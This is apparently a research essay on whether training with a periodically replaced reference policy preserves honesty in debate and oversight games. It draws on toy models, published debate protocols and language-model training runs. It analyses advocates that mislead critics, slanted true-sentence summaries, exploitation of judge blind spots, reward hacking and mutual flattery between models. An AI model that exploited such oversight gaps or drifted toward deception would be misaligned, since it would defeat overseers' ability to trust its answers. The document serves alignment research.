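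Iterated replacement can end at the wrong equilibrium even when payoffs are exact. In the lopsided pennies game, Leal set the first reference to the equilibrium with c = 0.32. Yu and colleagues prove that a replacement leaves a full-support equilibrium unchanged, so the chain should have stayed there, but it ended at a different equilibrium, near 0.186. This probably happened because the algorithm replaced the reference before it had finished solving the regularized game, since runs that never replaced the reference hit their targets almost exactly. The usual measure of convergence doesn't detect this error, because no opponent can exploit either equilibrium.

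None of the games involves honesty, and bluffing in Kuhn poker is a poor stand-in for dishonesty because the rules allow it and all but one of the equilibria require some. The lopsided pennies game would allow a simple first test. Suppose the safe row counts as honest, the other two rows count as tricks, and the row player starts with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Because x₁x₂²/x₃³ is preserved, the final probability of honest play would be 0.905 for every τ and every full-support start for the column player. Adding a column that the column player abandons, and that has a higher payoff against one of the tricks than against honesty, would show how far the path term moves the result from 0.905.

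## What happens when dishonesty pays slightly more?

An honest start survives in the toy game because misleading a critic who checks earns exactly what honesty earns. If the judge is slightly too lenient, so that misleading such a critic earns 0.01 instead of 0, then misleading earns more than honesty against every critic, and the advocate always misleads in the only equilibrium. The chain converges to an equilibrium, so it reaches this one from every start with full support. The first reference can determine which equilibrium the chain reaches when there are several, but it can't keep the advocate at a policy that isn't an equilibrium.

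The decline can be slow, though. When τ = 1, the advocate's honesty starts at 0.9, and the critic starts by checking half the time, honesty is about 0.29 after a hundred replacements, compared with 0.517 when there is no bonus for misleading. Real training stops at some point, so the speed of the decline matters as well as its limit.

### A bonus of one hundredth

To see how quickly the odds of honesty fall, suppose a single agent is initially six times as likely to give an honest answer as a deceptive one. If the deceptive answer's reward is 0.01 higher and τ = 0.1, one penalised round multiplies the odds of honesty by exp(−0.01/0.1), or about 0.905.

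If the reference never changes, the odds fall to about 5.4 to 1 and stay there however long training continues. Each replacement of the reference multiplies the odds by 0.905 again.

| Replacements | Honest : deceptive, permanent reference | Honest : deceptive, chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 : 1 | 6 : 1 |
| 1 | 5.4 : 1 | 5.4 : 1 |
| 10 | 5.4 : 1 | 2.2 : 1 |
| 18 | 5.4 : 1 | 0.99 : 1 |
| 50 | 5.4 : 1 | 0.04 : 1 |

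Deception overtakes honesty at the 18th replacement, and by the 50th it is about 25 times as likely. In general, the reversal takes (τ/gap) · log(starting odds) replacements, where the gap is the extra reward for deception. This number grows only logarithmically with the starting odds, so even if honesty starts a million times as likely as deception, deception overtakes it at the 139th replacement.

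Raising τ to 1 would postpone the original reversal to the 180th replacement, but it would also make all other learning ten times slower. Stopping early is more useful. At τ = 0.1, each replacement makes an answer that earns 1 less than the honest one about 22,000 times less likely relative to it. After two replacements, that answer has practically vanished, while the odds of honesty over deception are still 4.9 to 1. This works because the reward difference that training is meant to act on is a hundred times larger than the one that favors deception.

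### How many replacements an honest start can withstand

The same calculation gives a guarantee for games. A pair of policies z* = (x*, y*) is "within ε of equilibrium" if the two players' possible gains from deviating add up to at most ε. In the toy game with the bonus, an honest advocate and a critic who always checks are within 0.01 of equilibrium, because the advocate could gain 0.01 by misleading and the critic could gain nothing.

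For an exact equilibrium, each replacement brings the chain closer or leaves the distance unchanged. The proof of that inequality produced the remainder

(x*ᵀA y_new − x_newᵀA y*)/τ

which is never negative when z* is an equilibrium. For a pair within ε, it can be slightly negative:

1. Let a be the most the advocate could gain by deviating from z*. Then x_newᵀA y* is at most x*ᵀA y* + a.
2. Let b be the most the critic could gain. Then x*ᵀA y_new is at least x*ᵀA y* − b.
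3. Since a + b ≤ ε, the remainder is at least −ε/τ.

Carrying this through the rest of the proof gives

KL(z*‖z_new) ≤ KL(z*‖z_old) − KL(z_new‖z_old) + ε/τ

The divergence from the honest pair can therefore grow by at most ε/τ per replacement, and by at most Kε/τ over K replacements. Now let p be the first reference conditioned on the honest actions, and suppose that p and some critic policy y* are together within ε of equilibrium. The honesty floor from the exact case then becomes

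h(K) ≥ h(0) · exp(−KL(y*‖y(0))) · exp(−Kε/τ)

The last factor is new. To keep a fraction f of the original floor, K can be at most (τ/ε) · log(1/f). With τ = 0.1, this gives:

| ε | Replacements that keep 90% of the floor | Replacements that keep half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 69 |
| 0.0001 | 105 | 693 |

The guarantee can understate honesty. In the single-agent example, the guaranteed honesty after 18 replacements is 0.14, while the true honesty is 0.50. But in the long run, true honesty falls at the same exponential rate as the guarantee, so no bound with a slower rate could hold in general.

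If honesty instead earns δ more than dishonesty against every critic, each replacement multiplies the odds of dishonesty by at most exp(−δ/τ), and the starting reference doesn't affect the limit. It can still strongly affect a run that stops well before τ/δ replacements. For a proposed oversight game, one therefore needs to know both which behaviour earns more and by how much.

### Debate games in which honesty is strictly better

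*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest result so far. In its protocol, the advocate answers a yes-or-no question, breaks its answer into subclaims and labels each one true or false. The critic picks one subclaim, and the advocate breaks that down in the same way. After d levels, a human judges the small claim that remains.

The critic can also win by showing that a breakdown is too sensitive to errors. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and the advocate labels two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be mislabeled, so a critic who picks at random from those labeled as supporting it finds a mislabeled one at least a quarter of the time. If the advocate instead relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single wrong label could reverse the result, and the critic might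 have to check all 50. The sensitivity is 4 in the two-thirds case. The protocol sets a limit ρ on sensitivity, and an advocate who exceeds it loses.

Li and colleagues prove that an honest advocate always wins if it can solve the subclaims and has a breakdown within the allowed limit. An advocate who gives a wrong answer loses with probability at least ρ^(−d) to a critic who follows the protocol. So when honesty guarantees a win, a policy that sometimes answers wrongly can't be an equilibrium policy, because it sometimes loses to a good critic. The advocate's first reference then has no effect on whether the answer it reaches in the limit is correct.

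The critic's starting reference still matters. An honest advocate wins whatever the critic does, so every critic policy, even a careless one, belongs to some equilibrium. The chain's limit keeps some probability on every action that an equilibrium uses, so it won't make a careless critic fully reliable. A developer who wants to keep using the critic after training would have to ensure its quality some other way.

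The preference for correct answers can also be very small. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the guaranteed difference is 1/1024. If the preference were no larger than that, an advocate that started six times as likely to give the wrong answer would need 184 replacements at τ = 0.1 to reach even odds. With d = 10, it would need about 188,000. The starting reference would then decide the outcome in practice, even though it would not affect the limit.

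If the debate is repeated on the order of ρ^d · log n times, where n is the length of the question, the critic almost certainly catches a wrong answer at least once, which raises the preference to nearly 1. Li and colleagues show that a checker cannot get by with far fewer human judgements. If every step of a breakdown has sensitivity at least ρ, a checker who asks for m judgements will accept some false claim almost as often as a true one, with a difference of at most m/ρ^d. Their proof assumes that the checker can only ask humans questions and cannot inspect how they reach their answers.

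Prover-estimator debate gives a weaker preference, which holds on average over questions. Here the critic doesn't have to find the false subclaim. It gives each subclaim a probability of being true, and the advocate earns reward by showing that a probability is wrong in a particular direction. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which the July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* corrects. In the corrected theorem, an honest advocate earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1), except on a small share of questions. For any advocate who is correct on a fraction c of questions, some critic holds its average payoff to at most

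c/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a slack term. Mistakes therefore cost the advocate something, but η can hide a few of them. If the slack and the remaining errors in training are each about 1% of the honest payoff, the theorem guarantees correct answers on more than 95% of questions. An honest start could still matter on the other 5%. Reducing the slack is expensive, since the bound on the critic's size grows as 1/η², so a tenfold reduction allows for a critic a hundred times larger.

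The guarantee requires that, on nearly all questions, the advocate can answer every subclaim and the arguments don't depend on small errors. It applies to Stackelberg equilibria, in which the advocate commits to a strategy and the critic then replies. The chain's limit is a Nash equilibrium, which may involve randomising over strategies, so the guarantee covers it only if the advocate's allowed strategies include randomised ones.

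These results all concern what a winning strategy would be, but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that the existence of such a strategy doesn't imply that anyone can find it. Even when honesty is the only equilibrium, an honest first reference might help by giving the winning strategy enough initial probability for training to discover it.

### Where a small reward for dishonesty remains

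Noisy human judgement makes exact honesty harder to enforce. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) consider an advocate who works through a long chain of reasoning and at each step reports the probability that a human would say yes. The critic can challenge one step. The judge collects many human opinions on that step and rejects the report if it is off by more than a set tolerance. An advocate with a true claim can win at least 3/5 of the time. A good critic keeps an advocate with a false claim from winning more than 2/5 of the time, so the payoff depends substantially on which side is right.

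Exact reporting is harder to guarantee, because an advocate can shade its probabilities within the tolerance and usually escape punishment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the final answer is not too sensitive to small changes in human judgement, and they set the tolerance so that shading moves the outcome by less than 1/150. If shading gained the advocate nearly that much, and the honest pair were otherwise an equilibrium, the guarantee on exact honesty would halve after about ten replacements at τ = 0.1. The advocate might end up slanting every step slightly while still reaching the right conclusion.

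Systematic mistakes by the judge are harder to bound. *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. It proposes letting the critic overwrite the judge's answers on that share of questions. If both players have unlimited computing power, the advocate can then win only with an argument that survives any such set of errors.

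It is hard to decide which questions the share refers to. Trained debaters may steer towards strange questions on which people are usually wrong, even if people rarely meet such questions normally. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern that optimisation concentrates the mistakes in research written by AI agents among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If debaters do steer this way, a developer who measured ε on ordinary questions before training would underestimate it, and the number of safe replacements in the table above would be too high.

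The reward for dishonesty can also be large. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, an advocate whose only honest argument is too sensitive is certain to lose. A dishonest advocate could present a less sensitive breakdown with false subclaims and win unless the critic picks one of them. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the theorem allows such an advocate to win up to 1,023 of 1,024 debates. Honest play is far from an equilibrium on such a question, so dishonest play would quickly replace an honest first reference. Repeating the debate and counting a single loss as defeat removes most of the dishonest advocate's advantage, but the verdict also goes against the honest advocate.

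### Are ties too rare to matter?

The rules of an oversight game can produce exact ties, so an honest start can still matter in the limit even though randomly drawn payoffs almost never tie. In a simpler protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that human judgement has no noise. The advocate writes out every step of its reasoning, the critic points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the claim is false, the critic can always find an error and win.

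The advocate on the losing side then earns 0 from every false argument, crude or subtle, as in the first column of the toy game. A critic that is still learning will miss some subtle errors, and these early wins push the advocate towards subtle lies, even if a perfect critic would catch both kinds. If the rules also let the advocate concede, conceding would earn 0 too, and the first reference would help determine whether the advocate concedes or lies. A small reward for conceding would break the tie in favour of honesty.

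Equivalent wordings produce ties as well. If a program checks only the final answer, it gives the same reward to every explanation that leads to the right answer, including a misleading one. Judges who ask a narrow question can also produce ties. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) propose checking AI-written research papers with questions such as whether a paper contains untrue claims, but they acknowledge that true but subtly misleading statements might pass. A judge who answers that question correctly would pass both a fair summary and a slanted one that contains only true sentences.

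A learned judge would probably give different wordings slightly different scores, and the chain would eventually settle on the wording with the highest score. If the differences were arbitrary, that wording could be honest or slanted, and it would more likely be whichever kind had more versions available.

Questions that nobody can judge effectively produce a tie, because a false claim earns almost exactly what a true one earns. Suppose an advocate claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both players that the claim is false, but neither can find a factor. In older debate protocols, the advocate can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range is empty. The critic has to guess repeatedly which range to challenge and has practically no chance of ending at a factor. Prover-estimator debate is designed to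 remove this loophole by letting the critic express doubt about every range without finding a factor.

Under the ε/τ bound, such ties needn't be exact for the first reference to matter. With τ = 0.1 and a reward difference of one millionth, a thousand replacements change the odds by only 1%, so the first reference counts almost as much as it would in an exact tie. Exact ties may be rare, but a reward difference far smaller than τ/K, where K is the number of replacements, has nearly the same effect, and differences that small are common on hard questions.

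### What a safety case would need

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute set out what a developer would have to show to argue that debate training had made a system safe. One requirement is that honest play is an equilibrium, which they explain to mean that no dishonest answer earns a higher reward. That wording allows a dishonest answer to earn the same reward as an honest one, so on its own it would let the first reference and the critic's early mistakes determine the outcome.

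A later, stricter step of their argument requires the system to err in at most a small fraction of cases in every approximate equilibrium that training might reach, which rules out ties on more than that fraction of questions. They don't think a strong argument of this kind is possible with current techniques. They have no way to show that a model isn't avoiding strategies that would earn it more reward, and they expect obtaining reliable human judgements to be among the hardest parts.

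Their plan also keeps training the system while it is in use, so that its error rate doesn't drift, but they don't specify what happens to the reference policy then. If the developer kept replacing it, K would grow for as long as the system was in use, and even a tiny reward for dishonesty would eventually outweigh an honest start. Keeping one reference permanently would cap the effect of that reward, as it did at 5.4 to 1 in the single-agent example.

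## What do noisy replacements do, and what do language-model training runs show?

The results so far assume that each replacement solves its regularized game exactly. A real training run estimates payoffs from samples and usually stops before reaching the solution, so every new reference contains some error. Later replacements correct some of these errors, but others persist.

Suppose the critic in the toy game has already learned to check every answer. If an error then makes the critic skim a little, later replacements reduce the skimming, because it lowers the critic's payoff whenever the advocate misleads. But later replacements don't reverse an error that makes the advocate slightly less honest. Honesty and misleading both earn the advocate 0 against a critic who checks, so the next replacement takes the slightly less honest policy as its reference and leaves it unchanged. In general,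 the chain corrects errors that move it off the Nash set but not errors that move it along the set.

With a permanent reference, errors would not build up from one round to the next, because each round would start from the original odds.

### A random walk in the odds

Suppose the advocate starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of honesty, the two actions always earn the same, and each replacement adds to the log-odds an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The log-odds then follow a random walk that starts at log 9, or 2.20, and has a standard deviation of 0.1 · √K after K replacements.

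The table gives the probability that misleading has become more likely than honesty. In the last column, each replacement also has a constant bias of 0.01 towards misleading.

| Replacements | Standard deviation of log-odds | Reversed, no bias | Reversed, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1% | 12% |
| 500 | 2.24 | 16% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 24% | 99% |

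Noise alone takes a long time to overturn an honest start because its effect grows only with the square root of the number of replacements, K, while the effect of a bias grows in proportion to K. The bias here is a tenth the size of the noise, but it cancels the starting advantage in about 220 replacements.

Unbiased noise also lowers honesty on average, because an advocate at 0.90 has more room to become less honest than more honest. Across many runs of this model, mean honesty falls from 0.90 to about 0.87 after 100 replacements and 0.78 after 500.

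If each replacement also pulled the log-odds a tenth of the way back to their starting value, the standard deviation would never exceed 0.1/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.23. The constant bias would shift the log-odds by only 0.1 in total, leaving the odds at about 8 to 1.

The noise comes partly from estimating payoffs. An error of 0.01 in the estimated payoff difference shifts the log-odds by 0.01/τ, which is 0.1 when τ = 0.1. A larger τ reduces the noise in each replacement but requires more replacements for the same amount of learning. To compare the two effects, suppose a run divides N samples evenly among K replacements, and a single sample estimates the payoff difference with standard deviation s. The variance of the accumulated noise is then

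(K/τ)² · s²/N

K/τ measures the total amount of learning, so τ makes no difference when the amounts of learning and data are fixed. With K/τ = 1,000 and s = 0.5, a run needs 250,000 samples to keep the standard deviation of the final log-odds at 1, and four times as many to halve it.

### Errors with a finite total

The chain can tolerate endless errors if they shrink fast enough. Suppose replacement k gets each player's log-probabilities wrong by at most eₖ. The divergence KL(z*‖z) depends on the current policies only through averages of their log-probabilities, so the error can raise it by at most eₖ for each player. Adding this to the inequality for exact replacements turns the honesty floor into

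h(K) ≥ h(0) · exp(−KL(y*‖y(0))) · exp(−2(e₁ + … + e_K))

If the errors have a finite sum, the floor stays above zero forever. The convergence proof for games with a full-support equilibrium still works, because a finite total error can't keep the chain moving indefinitely. Theorems about inexact proximal point methods commonly assume a finite sum for the same reason.

Errors of 0.1/k² meet the condition. Their sum is about 0.16, so the floor keeps at least 72% of its original height. Errors of 0.1/k do not meet it, because their sum grows slowly but without limit.

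Independent random errors partly cancel, so they only need to meet a weaker condition, that their variances have a finite sum. If the error at replacement k has standard deviation 0.1/k, the standard deviation of the log-odds never exceeds 0.13. One way to achieve this is to take k² times as many samples at replacement k, so the hundredth replacement would need 10,000 times as many as the first. Another is to raise τ in proportion to k. This needs no extra samples per replacement, but it slows learning so much that 1,000 replacements produce only about as much learning as 7.5 at the original τ.

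### Errors that favour one side

A critic that keeps making occasional mistakes produces a bias. In the toy game the equilibrium critic never skims, so any error can only add skimming, which rewards misleading. If the critic skims once in a thousand rounds, misleading earns 0.001 more than honesty on average. With τ = 0.1, that shifts the log-odds toward misleading by 0.01 per replacement, which matches the bias in the table exactly.

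Here the path term never stops growing, because a critic with a permanent error rate keeps skimming some of the time. The advocate's gain from this skimming eventually outweighs any starting odds. If the critic's remaining errors are careless objections that only an honest advocate can rebut, the same mechanism pushes towards honesty.

Stopping a round early can also favour whichever behaviour is already more common. An exact replacement leaves the odds between two equally rewarded answers unchanged, but ordinary gradient ascent does not. If a policy stores a separate score for each answer and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, the gradient of the expected reward J with respect to the score of answer i is

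xᵢ(rᵢ − J)

The factor xᵢ makes adjustments larger for more common answers. So if two correct answers each earn 1 and have probabilities h and d, the log-odds between them change at a rate of (h − d)(1 − J), in favour of the more common answer.

In the earlier single-agent example, exact replacements keep the odds of the honest answer over the deceptive one at 6 to 1. Gradient ascent in small steps, without a penalty, raises those odds to about 19 to 1 by the time the useless answer's probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.03. A penalty would restore the reference's odds if the round ran to completion, but if the developer replaces the reference before then, the higher odds become the new starting point. This would help a dishonest majority as much as an honest one. A neural network also shares parameters between answers, so its odds may change in other ways.

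Huang and colleagues prove a related result about REINFORCE, the simplest training method of this kind. Even if the base model starts with good coverage, meaning that it gives good answers enough probability for training to find them, coverage can become exponentially worse during training, with or without a KL penalty towards the base model. So the penalty need not preserve what the base model could do if training follows a bad path.

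### Replacing the reference in practice

The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model for mathematics, coding and logic, for 10,400 steps. It copied the latest policy into the reference every 400 steps, about 25 times in all, and used a KL weight of 0.001 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor model, used the same weight and interval.

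Both runs used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question (here 16) and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, none is above average, so the reward produces no update. Random drift between equally rewarded answers therefore has to start on questions where rewards still vary, although it can spread to other questions through the model's shared parameters.

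These runs did not solve each regularized problem exactly. With a penalty weight of 0.001, one exact replacement would multiply the odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, for a reward difference of 0.01, and would eliminate practically every wrong answer for a difference of 1. R1-Zero instead improved gradually over thousands of steps, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The learning rate and the number of steps must have limited how much the model changed in each round far more than the penalty did.

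A penalty this weak would also do little to protect honesty. Suppose the reference is honest 90% of the time and a policy abandons honesty completely. Its KL divergence from the reference is log 10, or 2.3, so the penalty is 0.0023, while a correct answer earns 1. If dishonesty earned slightly more than that penalty in extra reward, complete dishonesty would be worthwhile even if the reference never changed. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the exact threshold would differ in a real run.

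R1-Zero's rule-based rewards depended on the answer's correctness and format, but not on the language of the reasoning, and the model sometimes mixed Chinese and English in a single chain of thought. To address this problem, DeepSeek later added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. Mixing languages may therefore have had a small advantage over using one language, rather than being exactly tied with it. The run doesn't show whether replacing the reference contributed to the mixing.

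DeepSeek was more cautious with rewards that a model could exploit. In the second reinforcement-learning stage of R1, it used rewards from learned preference models only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, where the model earns reward without doing what its developers intended. This kind of early stopping also limits the effect of a small reward for dishonesty.

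### Resetting when progress stalls

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in eight successive runs, with a KL weight of 0.0001. They observed that as the model moves away from its reference, the KL penalty can come to dominate the training objective, which makes further updates smaller. They therefore reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving, rather than at fixed intervals. Some resets followed a sudden rise in KL divergence.

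The first run shows the effect most clearly. Scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply when the run was simply extended, but kept improving when the reference was reset and the other settings were left unchanged. However, each reset also cleared the optimizer's state, the running record of past gradients that determines the size of the next update, so either change could explain the recovery.

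Later runs changed more things at once, including the training data, the reward, the number of answers per question and the maximum length. By the end, average scores had risen by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the puzzle gains to the model learning the required answer format. Their results show that a model can improve for a long time with a moving reference, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from moving it. The team also kept the learning rate constant, so nothing in the schedule would make the errors shrink as the finite-sum condition requires.

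Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, used resets to remove a habit that models often start with, reasoning in English even when the question is in another language. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 1.1 for a correct answer with enough reasoning steps in the question's language. They gradually raised the required share of such steps from 10% to 95%. The initial reference slowed the switch to the question's language, so they reset it whenever the KL loss exceeded 0.2.

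On one mathematics benchmark, a four-billion-parameter model ended up writing about 97% or 98% of its reasoning steps in the question's language. A comparison model rewarded only for correctness did so in about 3% of steps or fewer, depending on the language. With a suitable curriculum, a bonus of 0.1 was therefore enough to reverse a strong tendency to reason in another language. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the resets, because the two models also had different rewards and curricula.

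The correctness-only model also illustrates how two behaviours can earn different average rewards even when the reward rule doesn't distinguish between them. Its reward ignored language, but these models tend to solve more problems in English, so English reasoning can earn more on average. Similarly, a reward for correctness alone would favour misleading explanations if they happened to accompany correct answers more often than honest ones did.

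### Comparing moving and fixed references

The most direct comparisons come from preference training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the odds of the preferred answer relative to a reference model, and its updates weaken as those odds rise above the reference's. Replacing the reference with the current model resets this difference to zero, so the updates return to their initial strength.

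In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of replacement on DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO. A hard update copies the current model into the reference after a set number of steps. A soft update moves the reference's parameters partway towards the current model's at every step.

The table gives length-adjusted win rates, in percent, for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares the model's answers with a baseline's. The soft update moved the reference 80% of the way at each step, and the hard update replaced it every 32 steps, or about 14 times in the run.

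| Method | Fixed reference | Soft update | Hard update |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |

The gains for DPO and IPO are large, but unnoticed differences between experiments could account for part of them, because Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from an earlier paper and reproduced its set-up for their own runs.

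Another test compared DPO runs with fixed and moving references, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and a dialogue dataset. When the reference was replaced every 64 steps, GPT-4 preferred the fixed-reference model in 51% of cases and the moving-reference model in 30%. But with replacement every 1,024 steps, it preferred the moving-reference model, by 43% to 35%. That run had only about 1,250 steps, so the reference was replaced just once.

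KTO's results were more erratic. Replacing the reference every 512 steps beat keeping it fixed by 40% to 34%, but replacing it every 64 steps lost by 88% to 3%, and every 1,024 steps lost by 79% to 12%. A moving reference is therefore not reliably better, and the best interval depends on the method, model and task.

Models trained with moving references also reached higher peak scores, at a greater KL divergence from the starting model. Fixed-reference methods began to deteriorate at a lower divergence. Moving farther from the starting model is good for fixing its weaknesses, but it also means that improved scores are a poor measure of how much of its behaviour remains.

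Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation experiment also favoured the moving reference, but it too measured overall quality and not the odds of an honest answer over a misleading one that earns the same reward.

### Using the last policy and the first reference together

Nash preference optimization trains a language model towards an equilibrium of a preference game like those Chen and colleagues study. Its iterative versions update the model, use it to generate new answers, and update it again. The previous policy serves as a moving reference, and some versions also keep the first policy as a reference.

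Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, tested INPO, a method that uses both. With step size η and a weight β on the first reference, an exact update is

log π_new = (1 − ηβ) log π_last + ηβ log π_first + η · (win rate against π_last) + constant

Each iteration moves the log-odds a fraction ηβ of the way back to the first reference and then adds the new gains. At the default setting, 1/η is 0.0075 and β is 0.0025, so the fraction is one third, much larger than the 10% in the random-walk model.

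The experiments used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained for three iterations with 20,000 prompts per iteration. Every setting was repeated three times. The scores are win rates on two chat benchmarks.

| Setting | 1/η | Pull towards first reference | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 34.8 | 36.4 |
| INPO, default | 0.0075 | 1/3 | 53.7 | 50.8 |
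| INPO, half | 0.00375 | 2/3 | 52.1 | 48.6 |
| INPO, quarter | 0.001875 | 2/3 | 46.3 | 38.7 |
| INPO, eighth | 0.0009375 | 2/3 | 30.2 | 17.7 |

At the last setting, the trained model scored below the starting model in all three runs. The proportional pull towards the first reference was twice the default, but the total penalty was an eighth as large, so each estimated win rate had eight times the effect on the log-odds. The effect of any errors in those estimates would have grown by the same factor. A pull towards the first reference limits how errors accumulate between iterations, but it can't prevent a large error in a single update.

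Nan and colleagues added a term that keeps each policy closer to the previous one, and chose which answers to compare more deliberately. Their version scored 58.3 on AlpacaEval 2 at the setting where INPO scored 30.2. This supports instability as the cause, although they changed more than one thing.

They also show that INPO can fail to find a good answer that is rare under the first reference. In the worst case, the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with 1/β. The exact chain avoids this problem because it updates every answer, sampled or not. In practice, the dependence on sampling could protect an honest start. R1-Zero's training sampled 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in total, so an answer with a probability of one in a hundred million on every question would probably never have appeared. Training can't directly reward a dishonest answer that it never samples,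 though rewards for similar answers could still make it more likely.

### What does a fixed reference preserve?

Keeping the original model as a permanent reference can also cause problems. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a mathematics model that began to deteriorate after a long period of improvement. When training resumed from the best checkpoint, performance stagnated with that checkpoint as the reference and fell rapidly with the original base model as the reference. By then, penalizing divergence from the base model partly penalized what the model had learned since.

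*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that a base-model reference preserves only behaviour the base model already had. It compares the KL penalty with replay, which retrains the model on its earlier successes. On coding problems, the base model could already solve nearly everything given 64 attempts, and the penalty preserved most of that ability. On mathematics, where the base model could solve fewer problems, the model lost more of its earlier successes with the penalty than with replay.

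For honesty, the choice of reference model matters as much as whether to keep a fixed reference. If the base model is already honest, keeping it as the reference can help later versions stay honest. But if the model became honest during later training, a penalty for moving away from the base model could make it less honest again.

The direction of the KL divergence also limits the protection. Language-model training normally uses KL(policy‖reference), as the chain does. *ARMOR* explains that this penalises answers that are unlikely under the reference but not the loss of likely ones. If the reference splits its probability equally between two honest styles, dropping one entirely gives a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69. With a KL weight of 0.001, the penalty is less than a thousandth of a point. A policy can therefore stay close to its reference by this measure while losing much of its variety.

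### Evidence on truthfulness

The nearest thing to a comparison on honesty uses TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* to compare several ways of training the same nine-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Reference during training | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 70.75 |
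| DPO | First model | 71.24 |
| SPPO | Last policy | 71.48 |
| INPO | Last policy and first model | 71.24 |
| TD-MNPO | Mixture of past policies | 70.26 |
| SimPO | None | 63.40 |

The scores for a fixed and a moving reference differ by 0.24 points, or about two of the benchmark's 817 questions. SimPO, which has no reference, scored more than seven points below the starting model. This suggests that removing the reference might be riskier than moving it. But each method also has a different training objective, so the table can't show that the reference caused any of these differences.

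The comparisons by Gorbatovski and colleagues come closer to changing only the reference. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, versions of the same method with fixed and moving references scored within about 1.3 points of each other. On 150 provocative prompts, GPT-4 rated the moving-reference versions of DPO higher for correctness at the best update settings. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules, succeeded between 94% and 100% of the time against every model, leaving little room for a difference.

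These results make it unlikely that a few replacements always cause a large loss of factual accuracy. They are much weaker evidence about honesty, because a model that can answer a question correctly may still agree with a user who gets it wrong, or may invent an answer to a question it can't answer. None of these studies compares fixed and moving references on honesty, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination while keeping everything else the same.

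The chain's theory also predicts the odds between honest and misleading answers that earn the same reward, which benchmark averages don't measure. A direct test would start with an honest model and questions on which the judge has been shown to reward both kinds of answer equally. Several copies of the model would be trained with a fixed reference and several with a moving one, using the same data, optimizer and KL weight, and the odds would be measured before every replacement. Resetting the optimizer on the same schedule in both groups would remove the ambiguity in NVIDIA's experiment.

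Repeated runs would also distinguish noise from bias. If each replacement adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the log-odds, and no bias, then after 25 replacements, the number in R1-Zero's training, the log-odds in the moving-reference group should have a standard deviation of about 0.5 and an unchanged mean. From starting odds of 9 to 1, most runs would end with odds between about 5 to 1 and 15 to 1, and hardly any would reverse. If the noise were 1 per replacement, about a third would reverse. A shift in the mean would instead suggest a bias, such as a critic that keeps missing the same kind of lie.

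## What changes in games that are not zero-sum?

The convergence proof and the honesty floor both assume that one player's gain is the other's loss. Many ways of training language models together break this assumption. For example, a model that writes answers and a model that grades them may both get more reward when they agree, whether or not the answer is true. In games like this, an honest start can determine the outcome or have no effect on it.

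### Two conventions, one of them honest

Suppose two models review each other's work, and each can be honest or flattering. The payoffs are invented, and both models receive the number shown:

| | Second model is honest | Second model flatters |
|---|---|---|
| First model is honest | 1 | 0 |
| First model flatters | 0 | 2 |

If both are honest, neither gains by changing alone, and the same is true if both flatter. In a third equilibrium, each is honest with probability 2/3.

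These equilibria have different values (1, 2 and 2/3) and don't form a convex set. Halfway between full honesty and full flattery, each model is honest half the time and earns 0.75, but it could earn 1 by always flattering. The models also can't take their policies from different equilibria, because an honest model paired with a flattering one earns nothing.

The convergence proof fails at its third step, which requires the remainder to be nonnegative. The remainder is the sum of each player's gain from switching to its equilibrium policy while the other keeps its new policy, divided by τ. In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs from the new policies cancel in this sum. Here both players receive the same payoff, so the payoffs don't cancel.

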